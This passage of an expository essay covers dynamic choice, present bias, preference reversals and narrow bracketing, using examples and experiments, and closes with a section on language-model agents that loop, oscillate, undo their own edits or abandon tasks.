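Wise choice seems to me the most sensible advice for someone who wants to keep her hours. She uses as much resolve as she has and doesn't count on more. But it can't settle whether her preferences are rational, because two gardeners with the same preferences can get different results, depending only on their self-control.

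### Selves that cooperate

Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, treats the agent at each decision as a separate self and asks how much these selves must cooperate to avoid dominated plans. Like the ticket holder, his agents dislike unknown probabilities.

In his main example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will toss a fair coin and then draw a ball. Using $1 for Jaffray's small bonus, the agent has two options:

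- She can take a deal now that gives her $1, plus $100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow.
- She can wait for the toss and then choose between two tickets. One pays $100 on red. The other gives her $2, plus $100 on black if the coin landed heads, or on yellow if it landed tails.

The deal gives her a one in three chance of the $100, because the coin is equally likely to pick either of the unknown colours. If she waited and always chose the second ticket, she would win in the same cases and have $1 more. But she knows that after the toss she would choose red, since its chance of one in three is known and the chance of black or yellow is not. Waiting therefore seems to offer her the same chance of $100 with no bonus, so she takes the deal. She ends up $1 worse off than under another available plan, however the coin lands and whichever ball is drawn.

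The obvious remedy is to compare all the plans at the start and stick to the best one, but this can take too much computation. Suppose an agent makes five choices between two options, with a coin toss after each of the first four. She has to consider only 341 nodes if she works backward, but more than two billion plans if she compares them all at the start. Jaffray therefore wants forms of cooperation that still let the agent do most of the computation by working backward.

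In the mildest form, which he calls justifiable choice, each self promises only to avoid moves that belong only to dominated plans. The agent removes those moves from the tree and then chooses as a sophisticated chooser would. This is enough to stop her from paying to return to an earlier position or to avoid learning something, since refusing to pay would always leave her with the same opportunities and more money. In the urn example, she no longer takes the early deal.

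But justifiable choice can still lead to a dominated plan. One self may start one good plan, and a later self may switch to another. A third plan may then do better than the combination, whatever happens.

To prevent this, Jaffray lets the selves choose only among parts of complete plans he has already checked. He gives every possible event a positive weight and works backward to find the plan with the highest weighted total. No other plan can dominate that one, because a dominating plan would have a higher total. He repeats this with different weights to get a short list. Starting from the last decision, each self then picks the continuation it likes best from the list, and the plan they end up with is undominated.

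The selves may have to give up a lot for this. Jaffray also describes a limited version in which each self will accept a plan only if it is at most a fixed amount worse than the best one that self could secure. This version is more realistic, but it can fail because the list may not contain a plan that all the selves will accept.

His procedures assume that the agent can measure her gains on a single scale, which the gardener can't do with her flower bed. Still, she could adopt the mildest promise and never spend an hour on a position she could have without spending it. In winter she would keep her hour, and in spring she would move the bed to B. She would need more cooperation to keep the bed at A, because her autumn self would have to give up C.

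### What a resolute agent needs

To keep a plan, the gardener has to remember it and have enough self-control to carry it out. Rabinowicz observes that this ability varies from person to person, is usually stronger over short periods than long ones, and can be improved with practice. A plan that runs from winter to autumn is therefore harder to keep than one that lasts an afternoon.

She also has to be right about how much self-control she has. If she overestimates it in winter, she loses little, because she leaves the bed alone in winter and spring, gives in when autumn comes, and ends up with C and all her time. If she made the same mistake in her first garden, she would plan to stop at B, fail to keep to the plan, and lose three hours, as the naive gardener did.

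She also needs a rule for when to reconsider. If a new gutter starts to drip on A in July, it would be foolish to leave the bed there in autumn because of a decision she made before the gutter existed. A reasonable rule is to reconsider if she learns something that would have changed the plan she made in winter. Her wish to have the bed at C doesn't qualify, since she knew about it when she made the plan. She may let the bed get waterlogged if she applies the rule too strictly, but applying it too loosely would let her use any small change in the weather as an excuse to move the bed.

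Sticking to a plan may be unpleasant in itself. If the gardener spends every day of October wishing the bed were at C, leaving it alone makes her worse off. She may reasonably prefer to spend an hour in winter fixing it in place so that she doesn't have to think about it again.

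## Preferences that change or fluctuate between steps

The gardener can waste hours with only two positions, rather than a cycle of three, if her preferences change. If she spends an hour moving the bed from A to C in March, then comes to prefer A and spends another hour moving it back in April, she has lost two hours even though her preferences were never cyclic.

An agent might undo its own work in this way for three reasons:

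- It has a fixed cycle. The gardener's preferences stay the same, and each move makes the next one attractive.
- Its preferences change with time. They contain no cycle on any one day, but a later day's preferences conflict with an earlier day's.
- Its choices vary at random. The gardener leans slightly towards one position this week and another next week, for no lasting reason.

We could find out which reason applies by asking her to compare every pair of positions on one day, then repeating the questions on other days.

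| Source | All pairs on one day | The same pair on different days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | Her answers form a circle | She gives the same answer |
| Change with time | No circle | Her answer shifts in a predictable direction |
| Random variation | Perhaps a circle, but it doesn't last | Her answers scatter |

### Rewards that come closer

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that a person who makes the best plan for her future spending generally won't keep to it when she is free to reconsider, even if her circumstances and desires turn out exactly as she expected. The exception is someone who discounts the future at a constant rate, so that a satisfaction t years away has weight kᵗ.

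If k is 0.9, next year counts for 0.9 and the year after for 0.81. A year later, those same two years count for 1 and 0.9. The ratio between the weights hasn't changed, so she would still divide her money between them as she planned.

Now suppose an agent gives every future day half the weight of the present day, however far away it is. On Monday, the agent weights Tuesday and Wednesday equally, but on Tuesday it gives Tuesday twice the weight of Wednesday. Economists call this extra weight on the present "present bias".

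An agent with this bias can have a reward of 10 on day 2 for free. On day 1 she can pay 1 to reserve a reward of 15 on day 3 instead. The later reward is worth 7.5 to her now and the earlier one 5, so she pays the 1 to gain 2.5. On day 2 she can still cancel, and she does, because the 10 is now worth its full 10 to her and the 15 still only 7.5. She ends up with 9 when she could have had 10.

This is a loss by her standards on either day. On day 1 she would rather keep the 1 than spend it on a reservation she won't use, and on day 2 she gets the same 10 either way.

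Starting a project and then giving it up can have the same effect. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, describe an agent who can pay 1 now and 4 later to earn a reward of 7. She halves future amounts, so the total cost looks like 3 and the reward like 3.5, and she starts. Once she has paid the 1, the remaining cost of 4 is immediate and the reward still looks like 3.5, so she quits and gets no reward.

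### Knowing that you will change

The agent who pays for the reservation is naive, because she assumes that she will still want the 15 on day 2. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would cancel, so she keeps her 1. If the reservation were binding, she would pay up to 2.5 for it. Strotz calls binding oneself in this way precommitment. He chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. The gardener who fixed her bed in winter also paid to bind herself, but her preferences were not going to change.

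Strotz recommends that an agent who can't bind herself choose the best of the plans she will actually follow. He thinks it irrational to keep to a plan merely because it once looked best, so he would not accept resolute choice.

Foresight can also make things worse. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes a cinema that shows a better film on each of four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the viewer, who gives future amounts half weight. In one version she has to miss a film to write a report, and in the other she has a coupon for only one film.

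| Viewer | Film she misses for the report | Film she sees with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 | 13 |
| Naive | 13 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 3 |

The naive viewer keeps putting the report off because missing next week's film always seems less bad than missing today's. The sophisticated viewer knows that she would put it off again on the third Saturday and miss the best film, so she writes it on the second.

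With the coupon, the same foresight leads her to see the worst film today. She knows that on the third Saturday she would take the 8, since the future 13 would then be worth only 6.5 to her. On the second Saturday she would therefore take the 5, since the future 8 would be worth only 4. Today she therefore chooses between 3 now and a future 5, which is worth 2.5 to her, and she takes the 3.

A sophisticated agent can even choose something worse in every respect. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, she has to do something once in the next three days:

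- Doing it on day 1 brings no reward and costs 1 later.
- Doing it on day 2 brings 5 at once and costs 8 later.
- Doing it on day 3 brings 1 and costs nothing.

She would like to wait until day 3, but she knows that on day 2 she would value acting at 5 − 4 = 1 and waiting at only 0.5, so she would act then. On day 1, she values acting on day 2 at −1.5 and acting immediately at −0.5, so she acts immediately. She loses 1 when she could have gained 1 by waiting until day 3.

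Even a very slight bias can cause a large loss if its effects accumulate. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when an activity's burdens come before its rewards, a naive agent can lose a lot through many small delays, while a sophisticated agent's loss shrinks towards zero as the bias does. When the rewards come first, the sophisticated agent can suffer the large loss instead.

Most people probably fall between these types. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) considers people who know that they are biased but misjudge by how much. When they have to reach a fixed goal, overestimating their bias is safer than underestimating it. Those who underestimate it can incur exponentially more than the minimum cost, while those who overestimate it can lose only a limited amount. Someone who believes she counts present costs three times as heavily as future ones, when the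 true figure is lower, incurs at most three times the minimum cost.

### Pain that has passed

Many people care less about a pain once it is over. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, argues that this preference can also lead to a pointless loss if the person is sufficiently averse to risk, meaning that she will always accept some increase in expected pain to narrow the gap between a good outcome and a bad one.

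On Monday a patient learns that she will have one of two courses of surgery, each equally likely. The early course means four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, while the late course means three hours on Thursday. Either way, she will forget any operation she has had. The hospital offers her one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, and both affect only Thursday's pain.

| | Early course | Late course |
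|---|---|---|
| Total pain without pills | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| Effect of Monday's pill | 29 minutes less | 31 minutes more |
| Effect of Wednesday's pill | 30 minutes more | 30 minutes less |
| Total pain with both pills | 5 hours 1 minute | 3 hours 1 minute |

Monday's pill narrows the gap between the two courses from two hours to one and adds a minute to her expected pain. Dougherty supposes that she will accept the extra minute of pain for the smaller gap, so she takes the pill.

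On Wednesday she doesn't know whether she has had Tuesday's operation. If she has, its four hours of pain no longer matter to her, and she has only 31 minutes of pain to come. If she hasn't, she has 3 hours and 31 minutes to come. The early course is now the better outcome for her, and the second pill narrows the gap between the two outcomes from three hours to two without adding to her expected pain. She takes that pill too, so she is certain to suffer a minute longer than if she had refused both.

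Foresight doesn't help, because she prefers to take each pill whether or not she takes the other. Dougherty compares her Monday and Wednesday selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. She could avoid the extra minute if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse the second pill.

One could reply that preferences held at different times don't have to agree, since people often become more conservative as they age without being irrational. Dougherty answers that such people have given up their earlier views, while the patient endorses both of her attitudes throughout.

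Dougherty hesitantly concludes that it is irrational to prefer pain to be past. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023) agrees that this preference is irrational in combination with strong risk aversion. But the example doesn't show which of the two is at fault. A risk-averse patient who cared about past pain as much as future pain would refuse Wednesday's pill, because it would widen the gap between her possible pain totals, and a patient who didn't mind risk would refuse Monday's, because it adds a minute to her expected pain.

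### What a change of mind reveals

A predictable change in preference can be hard to distinguish from random variation. The lecture slides *Time Preferences* suggest that random changes of taste should go in both directions, while present bias should push choices in one. Of a group of thirsty people, 60% chose juice now over twice as much in five minutes, but only 30% chose the smaller amount when both options were delayed by 20 minutes.

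But random changes can also favour one direction. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, discuss an experiment in which half the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only a fifth did so on the day. This looks like present bias, but a person without that bias could also switch in this way. Suppose she has a 20% chance of having overeaten by the day, in which case the healthy snack will be better for her by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy one will be better by 1. A week ahead, the healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so she chooses it. On the day, she will switch to the unhealthy snack four times out of five.

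Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem is widespread. If the options lie along a scale and a person likes them less the further they are from her favourite, her choices rule out consistent preferences with random changes in taste only if she prefers one option to another in advance and then reverses that ranking every time. Such complete reversals are rare. Researchers can learn more if people also value the options in something whose worth to them stays the same, such as money in the distant future.

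A real change in preference may also be unrelated to present bias. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, asked students to choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later. They made this choice for payments starting immediately and for payments starting in four weeks, then repeated the second choice four weeks later.

More than half of the participants gave consistent answers about the later payments. About half of the rest had shown no present bias at the start, since they had treated a week's delay the same whether it began immediately or in a month. Their patience had changed between the two sessions. Halevy suggests that some people might have needed cash at a time they hadn't anticipated.

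The most useful question to ask the gardener in winter is whether she would rather have the bed at C or at A in autumn. If her preferences run in a fixed cycle, she will already prefer C. If she prefers A in winter but reliably chooses C when autumn comes, her preference has changed.

### The cost of random switching

Suppose the gardener's preference between A and C changes at random. Each week, with probability p, she changes her mind and moves the bed, which takes c hours. She can expect to spend pc hours a week moving it, or npc hours over n weeks. If p is 5% and each move takes an hour, she can expect to spend two hours over 40 weeks and 20 hours over 400.

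This average holds even if the weeks aren't independent, as long as each has the same probability of a switch. If they are independent, then after 40 weeks the bed has about a 51% chance of being where it started. The chance that she never moved it is 13%, which leaves a 38% chance that she moved it and brought it back.

Those hours may not be a complete waste, because she had the bed at C while she preferred it there. A new preference lasts 20 weeks on average, which may be worth an hour's work. If she had carelessly moved the bed while still preferring A, she would have wasted the time, but this wouldn't be a money pump because the move went against her preferences.

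Switching is much more costly if it destroys progress. Suppose the bed needs k undisturbed weeks to take root, and each week there is an independent probability p that she digs it up and has to start again. Let E(k) be the expected number of weeks until it has rooted. She first needs k − 1 undisturbed weeks, and then one more week, in which she has a probability p of going back to the beginning. So

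E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + pE(k).

Since E(0) = 0, solving this for each k in turn gives

E(k) = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1)/p.

When p is 5%, a bed that needs 20 undisturbed weeks takes about 36 weeks on average, and one that needs 100 takes about 3,360 weeks, or nearly 65 years.

Saving progress greatly reduces the work lost to switching. A writer who abandons a chapter can usually keep the ones she has finished. If she saves her work after every m steps, and a switch destroys only the work done since the last save, the expected total is (k/m) × E(m). For a fixed m, this grows only in proportion to k, the length of the task.

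| Steps needed | No saved progress | Saved every 10 steps | Saved every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 27 | 21 |
| 50 | 240 | 67 | 53 |
| 100 | 3,360 | 134 | 105 |

These figures assume that the chance of a switch is the same at every step, whatever happened before. If the agent switched at exactly every twentieth step, she would still switch 5% of the time, but she would never complete 20 steps in a row without switching. If her switches came in bunches with long gaps between them, she would usually finish a long task much sooner than the formula predicts. She would also finish sooner if she became more attached to a plan as she made progress.

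If progress isn't saved, a slightly steadier agent can finish a task much sooner. Halving p from 5% to 2.5% halves the expected loss from moving the bed back and forth, but it cuts the expected length of the 100-step task by much more, from about 3,360 steps to about 460.

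## Narrow bracketing: deciding one choice at a time

An agent whose preferences never change and contain no cycles or gaps can still follow a dominated plan if it makes several choices separately when their results will add up. Economists call deciding this way narrow bracketing. A broad bracketer considers the choices together.

Suppose a cook wants as many pairs of one apple and one orange as she can get, and has a $12 voucher for each of two shops. The first shop sells apples at $1 and oranges at $2, and the second sells apples at $2 and oranges at $1. If she treats each shop as a separate problem, she buys four of each fruit at each one and goes home with eight pairs. Buying only apples at the first shop and only oranges at the second would have given her twelve. Her preferences are consistent, since she ranks every basket by the number of pairs in it.

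### Two decisions on one page

The best-known example involves risk. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at once and to look at both before answering.

| Decision | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 for sure (84% chose it) | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
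| Second | C: lose $750 for sure (13%) | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

Most participants (73%) chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. Adding the sure $240 to both results of D gives the combined outcomes of A and D. Subtracting the sure $750 from both results of B gives the combined outcomes of B and C.

| Pair | 25% chance of | 75% chance of |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | +$240 | −$760 |
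| B and C | +$250 | −$750 |

B and C together are the same as A and D together, plus $10. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one.

D is simply B with $1,000 taken off each result, so the two gambles carry the same risk. B is worth $250 on average, so someone who chooses A gives up $10 on average to avoid that risk. She then chooses D and takes on the same risk for no average gain. Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point. People tend to be cautious about gains and to gamble when they might avoid a loss.

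These attitudes can be consistent. Suppose someone values a gain of $x at √x and a loss of $x at −√x, and ranks gambles by their average value. She gives every gamble a number, so her preferences have no cycles or gaps. She chooses A (15.5) over B (7.9), and D (−23.7) over C (−27.4). But she values A and D together at −16.8, and B and C together at −16.6, so she prefers the pair she turned down. She would have noticed this if she had compared the pairs.

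She can also lose money this way without an exploiter. Suppose she owns a ticket for gamble B and owes someone $750. She sells the ticket for $240, and then her creditor lets her swap the debt for gamble D. She now has the same odds as at the start, but each possible outcome is $10 worse. The ticket's buyer gains $10 on average, but he needn't know about the debt, and nobody has to plan the two deals together.

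### Why almost any attitude to risk will do

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) prove that the problem doesn't depend on prospect theory. Their proof uses a gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount a person considers exactly as good as the gamble, and its risk premium, which is the gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent. The risk premium is how much she would give up on average to avoid the risk.

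Take any gamble L, and let L + k be the same gamble with $k added to every result. Suppose her risk premium for L + k is larger than her premium for L by some amount d. If her certainty equivalent for L is c, then her certainty equivalent for L + k is c + k − d. We can now give her two choices:

1. She can have L + k or slightly more than c + k − d for sure. She takes the sure amount.
2. She can have L or slightly less than c for sure. She takes L.

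Together, these choices give her L plus about c + k − d. The opposite choices would have given her L plus about c + k, which is the same gamble with about d more.

The square-root formula shows how large d can be. B has a certainty equivalent of $62.50, and D has one of −$562.50. The risk premiums are $187.50 and −$187.50, which differ by $375. She will take $63 for sure over B, and she will take D over a sure loss of $563. Together, these choices give her a 25% chance of gaining $63 and a 75% chance of losing $937. The opposite choices would have given her a 25% chance of gaining $437 and a 75% chance of losing $563, so both outcomes would have been $374 better.

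The theorem assumes only that her preferences are complete, that she prefers more money to less, and that each gamble has a certainty equivalent. Its conclusion doesn't apply to her if adding the same sum to every outcome of a gamble never changes her risk premium for it, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. If she also follows expected utility theory and dislikes risk, her utility for $x has the form −e⁻ʳˣ, up to a change of scale, where r is a positive number that measures how cautious she is.

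Suppose X is the result of one choice and Y is the result of an unrelated one. The average utility of the total, writing E for an average, is

−E[e⁻ʳ⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾] = −E[e⁻ʳˣ] × E[e⁻ʳʸ].

Any choice she makes about Y multiplies the value of every option for X by the same positive number. That choice can't change which option for X is best, so she loses nothing by deciding about X separately.

Few people are likely to have this attitude. Someone who did would pay as much to avoid a $1,000 gamble when she had a million dollars in the bank as when she had two thousand. Rabin and Weizsäcker report that economists widely agree this attitude is not the best description of how people choose. They also show that a person with any other smooth expected-utility attitude can end up with a dominated pair even if her bracketing is only slightly narrow, with nearly all the weight on her total winnings and a little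 on each choice by itself.

The exception also depends on the gambles being unrelated. Suppose a cautious person prefers $45 to a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and also prefers $45 to a ticket that pays $100 if the same coin toss lands tails. If she decides about each ticket separately, she ends up with $90, when the two tickets together would have paid her $100 for certain. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that when gambles can depend on the same event, a narrow bracketer is always safe from such losses only if she is indifferent to risk.

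The theorem shows that some pair of choices leads to a dominated combination, but not how often people face such a pair. Still, someone who makes many different decisions needs to face only one for their choices overall to be dominated.

### How often people choose the worse pair

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the original problem with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. They replaced the dollar amounts with £2.40, £10 and £7.50. The day before each session, they emailed participants to promise them £22 for coming, partly so that losing some of it would feel like a real loss.

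| Version | People | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Real money, two decisions | 53 | 28% |
| Imaginary money, two decisions | 44 | 34% |
| Imaginary money, amounts 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
| Real money, all four combinations shown | 45 | 0% |

The 28% is less than half the 60% that Tversky and Kahneman found with small real payments. But more than 28% of this group may have bracketed narrowly, because a narrow bracketer who likes risk would choose B and D, as 40% did.

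Rabin and Weizsäcker also surveyed a representative sample of Americans about imaginary sums. They used the original problem and three new pairs of decisions, in which the gambles were coin tosses.

| Pair of decisions | Average cost of the dominated choice | Chose it when separate | Chose it when combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| Second pair | $50 | 50% | 29% |
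| Third pair | $50 | 50% | Not tried |
| Fourth pair | $75 | 40% | 3% |

In the third pair, every possible total was a gain. People who added up the results would have had no losses to avoid by gambling, yet half made the dominated choice.

In the second pair, people chose between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Even when they saw the combinations, 29% picked the dominated one. Narrow bracketing can't fully account for this result, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they have no good explanation for it.

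They estimate that people made about 89% of the survey choices one at a time. This estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, which is false. A second calculation avoids that assumption by comparing two groups who had the same sixteen combinations available, but divided differently into separate decisions. Broad bracketers would ignore the division, so those in both groups should have made the same choices, apart from chance differences. The groups' answers differed so much that broad bracketers could have made at most 33% of the choices, whatever their attitudes to risk.

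People who correctly answered three mathematical questions made somewhat fewer dominated choices than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Testing each person separately

These experiments show that many people fail to combine their choices, but they can't show that a given person decides each choice separately. People can fail to combine choices in other ways, and someone who avoids A and D reveals little about how she decided. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) test each person for both kinds of bracketing.

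The participants made five decisions, each with one or two parts. In each part they divided a budget, and their payoff depended only on the total across the parts. Some parts appeared in more than one decision. A narrow bracketer should choose the same thing whenever the same part appears, regardless of any other part in the decision. A broad bracketer should choose the same total whenever the same totals are available, and should never choose a total that gives her less of everything than another available total.

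Ellis and Freeman ran the experiment with risky investments, with gifts to two strangers, and with imaginary goods whose cash value participants knew. Depending on the version, 40% to 43% of participants passed the tests for narrow bracketing, and 0% to 16% passed those for broad bracketing. Many people fitted neither model exactly. After allowing for how easily each model could fit by luck, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of people, broad bracketing 13%, and something in between 6%.

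An observer who sees only one part of the gift decision can easily mistake a broad bracketer's choice for unfairness. Ellis and Freeman found that every broad bracketer gave $14 to one stranger and $2 to the other in one part. In the other part, these participants gave the first stranger nothing and the second $12, so each received $14 in total. Most narrow bracketers tried to be fair within each part. In the shopping version, where participants earned money for themselves, broad bracketers earned $1.34 more on average than narrow ones across the two-part decisions.

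### Narrow bracketing and cycles

A narrow bracketer is like the myopic gardener, who treats each move of her flower bed as the only choice she will ever make. Both choose what they prefer every time, and we see the loss only when we add up their choices.

But a narrow bracketer can lose value without making a series of choices. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment made both decisions at once, so they had no future choices to predict and no plan to keep.

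Combining the choices also works for her in a way it can't for the gardener. If her preferences are complete and transitive, any finite set of combinations contains one that she likes at least as much as all the others. If she also prefers more money to less, that combination can't be dominated. Suppose the decisions come one after the other, she learns nothing in between, and she plans to choose B and then C. After choosing B, she has to compare the pair B and C with the pair B and D, and she has already ranked those pairs, so she has no reason to abandon her plan.

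The gardener's table of four plans combined all her choices, but it didn't give her a best plan. It could help her avoid moving the bed in a full circle, but if she chose any of the other three plans, she would reach a point where she preferred to move the bed again. In the year when she could fix the bed in place, she gave up an hour because she was thinking about the later seasons.

We can tell the two problems apart by showing someone the combined results of her choices. If she happily picks a better combination, her preferences were probably fine and she had only failed to add up the results. If she still prefers some other combination to whichever one she picks, the problem is in her preferences.

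### Is it worth the effort to combine?

Deciding one thing at a time saves a lot of work. Someone with twenty yes-or-no choices can make twenty separate comparisons instead of considering all 1,048,576 possible combinations. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the complexity of practical problems, such as choosing a set of investments, would keep people from combining their options without help from a computer. In an early draft, Ellis and Freeman suggested that narrow bracketing may be a rule of thumb, since few of their participants seemed to partly combine their choices.

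This is a good defence of people who don't compare a million combinations, but a weaker one of people who don't add two numbers. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) paid online workers to decode letter sequences. Everyone in the two main groups had to decode at least 15 sequences and could decode 15 more for extra pay. One group saw the totals, for example 15 sequences for $6 or 30 sequences for $7. The other saw only the additions, for example no extra sequences for $4 or 15 extra for $5, with a note at the top of the page about the 15 required sequences and a $2 fee.

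A broad bracketer would demand the same pay for the extra work in both cases. In one comparison, the workers who saw the totals wanted an average of $2.88, while those who saw the additions wanted only $2.07. A third group saw the same additions but had no required work, and wanted $2.31. The difference between $2.31 and $2.07 was too small for Fallucchi and Kaufmann to reject narrow bracketing at the usual 5% level. They argue that skipping the arithmetic could not have been a sensible way to save effort, because the workers only had to notice that 15 and 15 make 30, and add $2 to the pay.

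One possible reason to decide things separately is that adding two choices together is easy once you have thought of it, but checking every pair to see whether adding would help is not. The habit might then be worthwhile over a whole day, even if it wastes money in an experiment. But some people seem to look at both choices and still not combine them. When Ellis and Freeman encouraged participants in follow-up online experiments to examine both parts of a decision, more of them did, but few more bracketed broadly. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen everything they needed to combine the two parts. Some people may not know what to do with the information.

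An easier remedy is to keep deciding separately but use the same rates of exchange in every choice. Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove, under some technical conditions, that bracketing makes no difference to a person's choices only if the value she puts on a total is always the sum of the values she puts on its parts. If the cook treated an apple and an orange as equally valuable in both shops, she would buy only apples in the first and only oranges in the second, and go home with her twelve pairs without thinking about both shops at once. Someone who judged Tversky and Kahneman's gambles by their average payoffs would choose B, and could then choose either C or D without ending up with a dominated pair.

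Such a rule never leaves the cook with less of everything than she could have had, but it ignores what is already in her basket. If both shops sold apples at $1 and oranges at $2, she would come home with twenty-four apples and no oranges.

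## Loops, reversals and undone work in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model, which is a system trained to continue text, combined with software that lets the model act on a computer. It chooses each step separately and can carry a plan from one step to the next only in writing. These agents now write programs, search the web and run simulated businesses, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Researchers have started to count how often agents repeat steps or undo their own work.

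### How an agent runs

Most agents follow what *Slipstream* (2026) calls a reason-then-act loop:

1. The model reads the record so far, which contains the task, its earlier reasoning and actions, and their results.
2. It writes some reasoning and chooses an action, or tool call, such as opening a file or running a test.
3. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
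4. The model reads the longer record and chooses again, until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit.

*Wink* (2026), which describes a system for correcting coding agents while they work, treats each choice as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the record and the instructions, so the same record can lead to different actions. The model keeps no memory between steps apart from the record, which it rereads before each choice. A plan written at step 5 therefore affects step 50 only if the record still contains it and the model still gives it weight.

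A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so most harnesses replace the older part of an agent's record with a summary, which engineers call compaction. They often do this well before the limit because models work less well with long records. Some do it at fixed intervals. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), fixed-interval compaction often happens in the middle of a subtask and erases information the model still needs.

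A summary can record an agent's choice but omit the reason for it. Suppose an agent tries a fast sorting routine, finds that it fails on empty lists, and goes back to a slow one. If the summary records only that the program uses the slow routine, the agent may try to speed it up and make the same mistake again. The agent's preferences haven't changed, and the second attempt is as reasonable as the first, given what the agent can now read.

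A summary can also make a guess look like a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compaction an agent can't tell a plan it wrote from something it learned by acting. The graduate's memory rule and the resolute gardener's plan both need a better record than such a summary provides.

### Repeating, oscillating, undoing and abandoning

An agent is looping when it repeats a step and learns nothing new. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop if the agent makes the same tool call as before and gets the same result. The condition about the result matters because running a test again after changing the code is sensible. In one run, a small model called Qwen3-8B had to find servers on a grid and mark each one as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time.

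An agent oscillates when it goes back and forth between two states. In *MatToolBench* (2026), an agent trying to import a file into a materials-science program clicked alternately on two neighbouring entries in a dialog box. The screen at step 49 looked exactly as it had at step 45, and the agent was still in the dialog box when it ran out of steps.

An agent undoes its own change when it removes something it added or restores something it deleted. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer repeatedly ask coding agents to improve the same program. On a set of small programs, GPT-5.4 added and later deleted an average of 13 functions, classes or similar elements per program.

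An agent abandons a plan when it stops before finishing, despite having learned nothing that counts against the plan. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), where agents run a simulated vending-machine business, some wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, then turned to side issues or gave up. An agent can also loop after giving up. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) quotes an agent that announced at turn 71 that it was giving up and then kept repeating the announcement.

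The repeated search and the alternating clicks resemble the gardener's three moves. Both leave the task where it was, with fewer steps left to finish it. Undoing a change, however, is often right, and agents can also undo too little. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,724 successful fixes and found that 2,717 of the 15,191 pieces of code in them were unnecessary.

### How often agents repeat themselves

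The measured rate of repetition depends heavily on what researchers count. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that 21% of one web agent's actions were repetitions. *Improving Methodologies* counts only identical calls on three or more consecutive turns, and reports them in 12.4% of one model's samples.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of compaction on CodeGym, a set of tasks that each require many tool calls. With the full record, Qwen3-8B looped at least once in 29.0% of runs. This rose to 57.3% when the harness summarised the record at 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), and to 64.7% at 2,048 tokens. Those limits are far tighter than those most working agents face, but newer models also looped more after compaction. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped 2.9 times as often. Part of that increase may come from comparing all the full-record runs with only the summarised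 runs long enough to trigger compaction, since longer runs have more chances to loop.

In all six models compared, runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one, at average rates of 59.5% and 33.4%, though hard tasks could cause both loops and failures. Cemri and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), annotated more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, including step repetition. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied these categories to newer models and found that step repetition was the most common failure. But with Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and only 59% of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring.

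Longer runs don't necessarily contain more wasted steps either. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 coding runs by 117 models. Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to extra-high increased its actions per task from 31.3 to 54.4. More than half of the extra actions were spent exploring and reading code, and the number of actions after the last useful one fell by 0.5.

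### How often they undo their work

Jiang and colleagues tested five models across two widely used coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on 50 short programs that were already clean and 10 larger ones from student coursework. A simulated developer asked each model ten times to refactor each program, which means to improve the code without changing what it does, but never said what to change or why. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, yet the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

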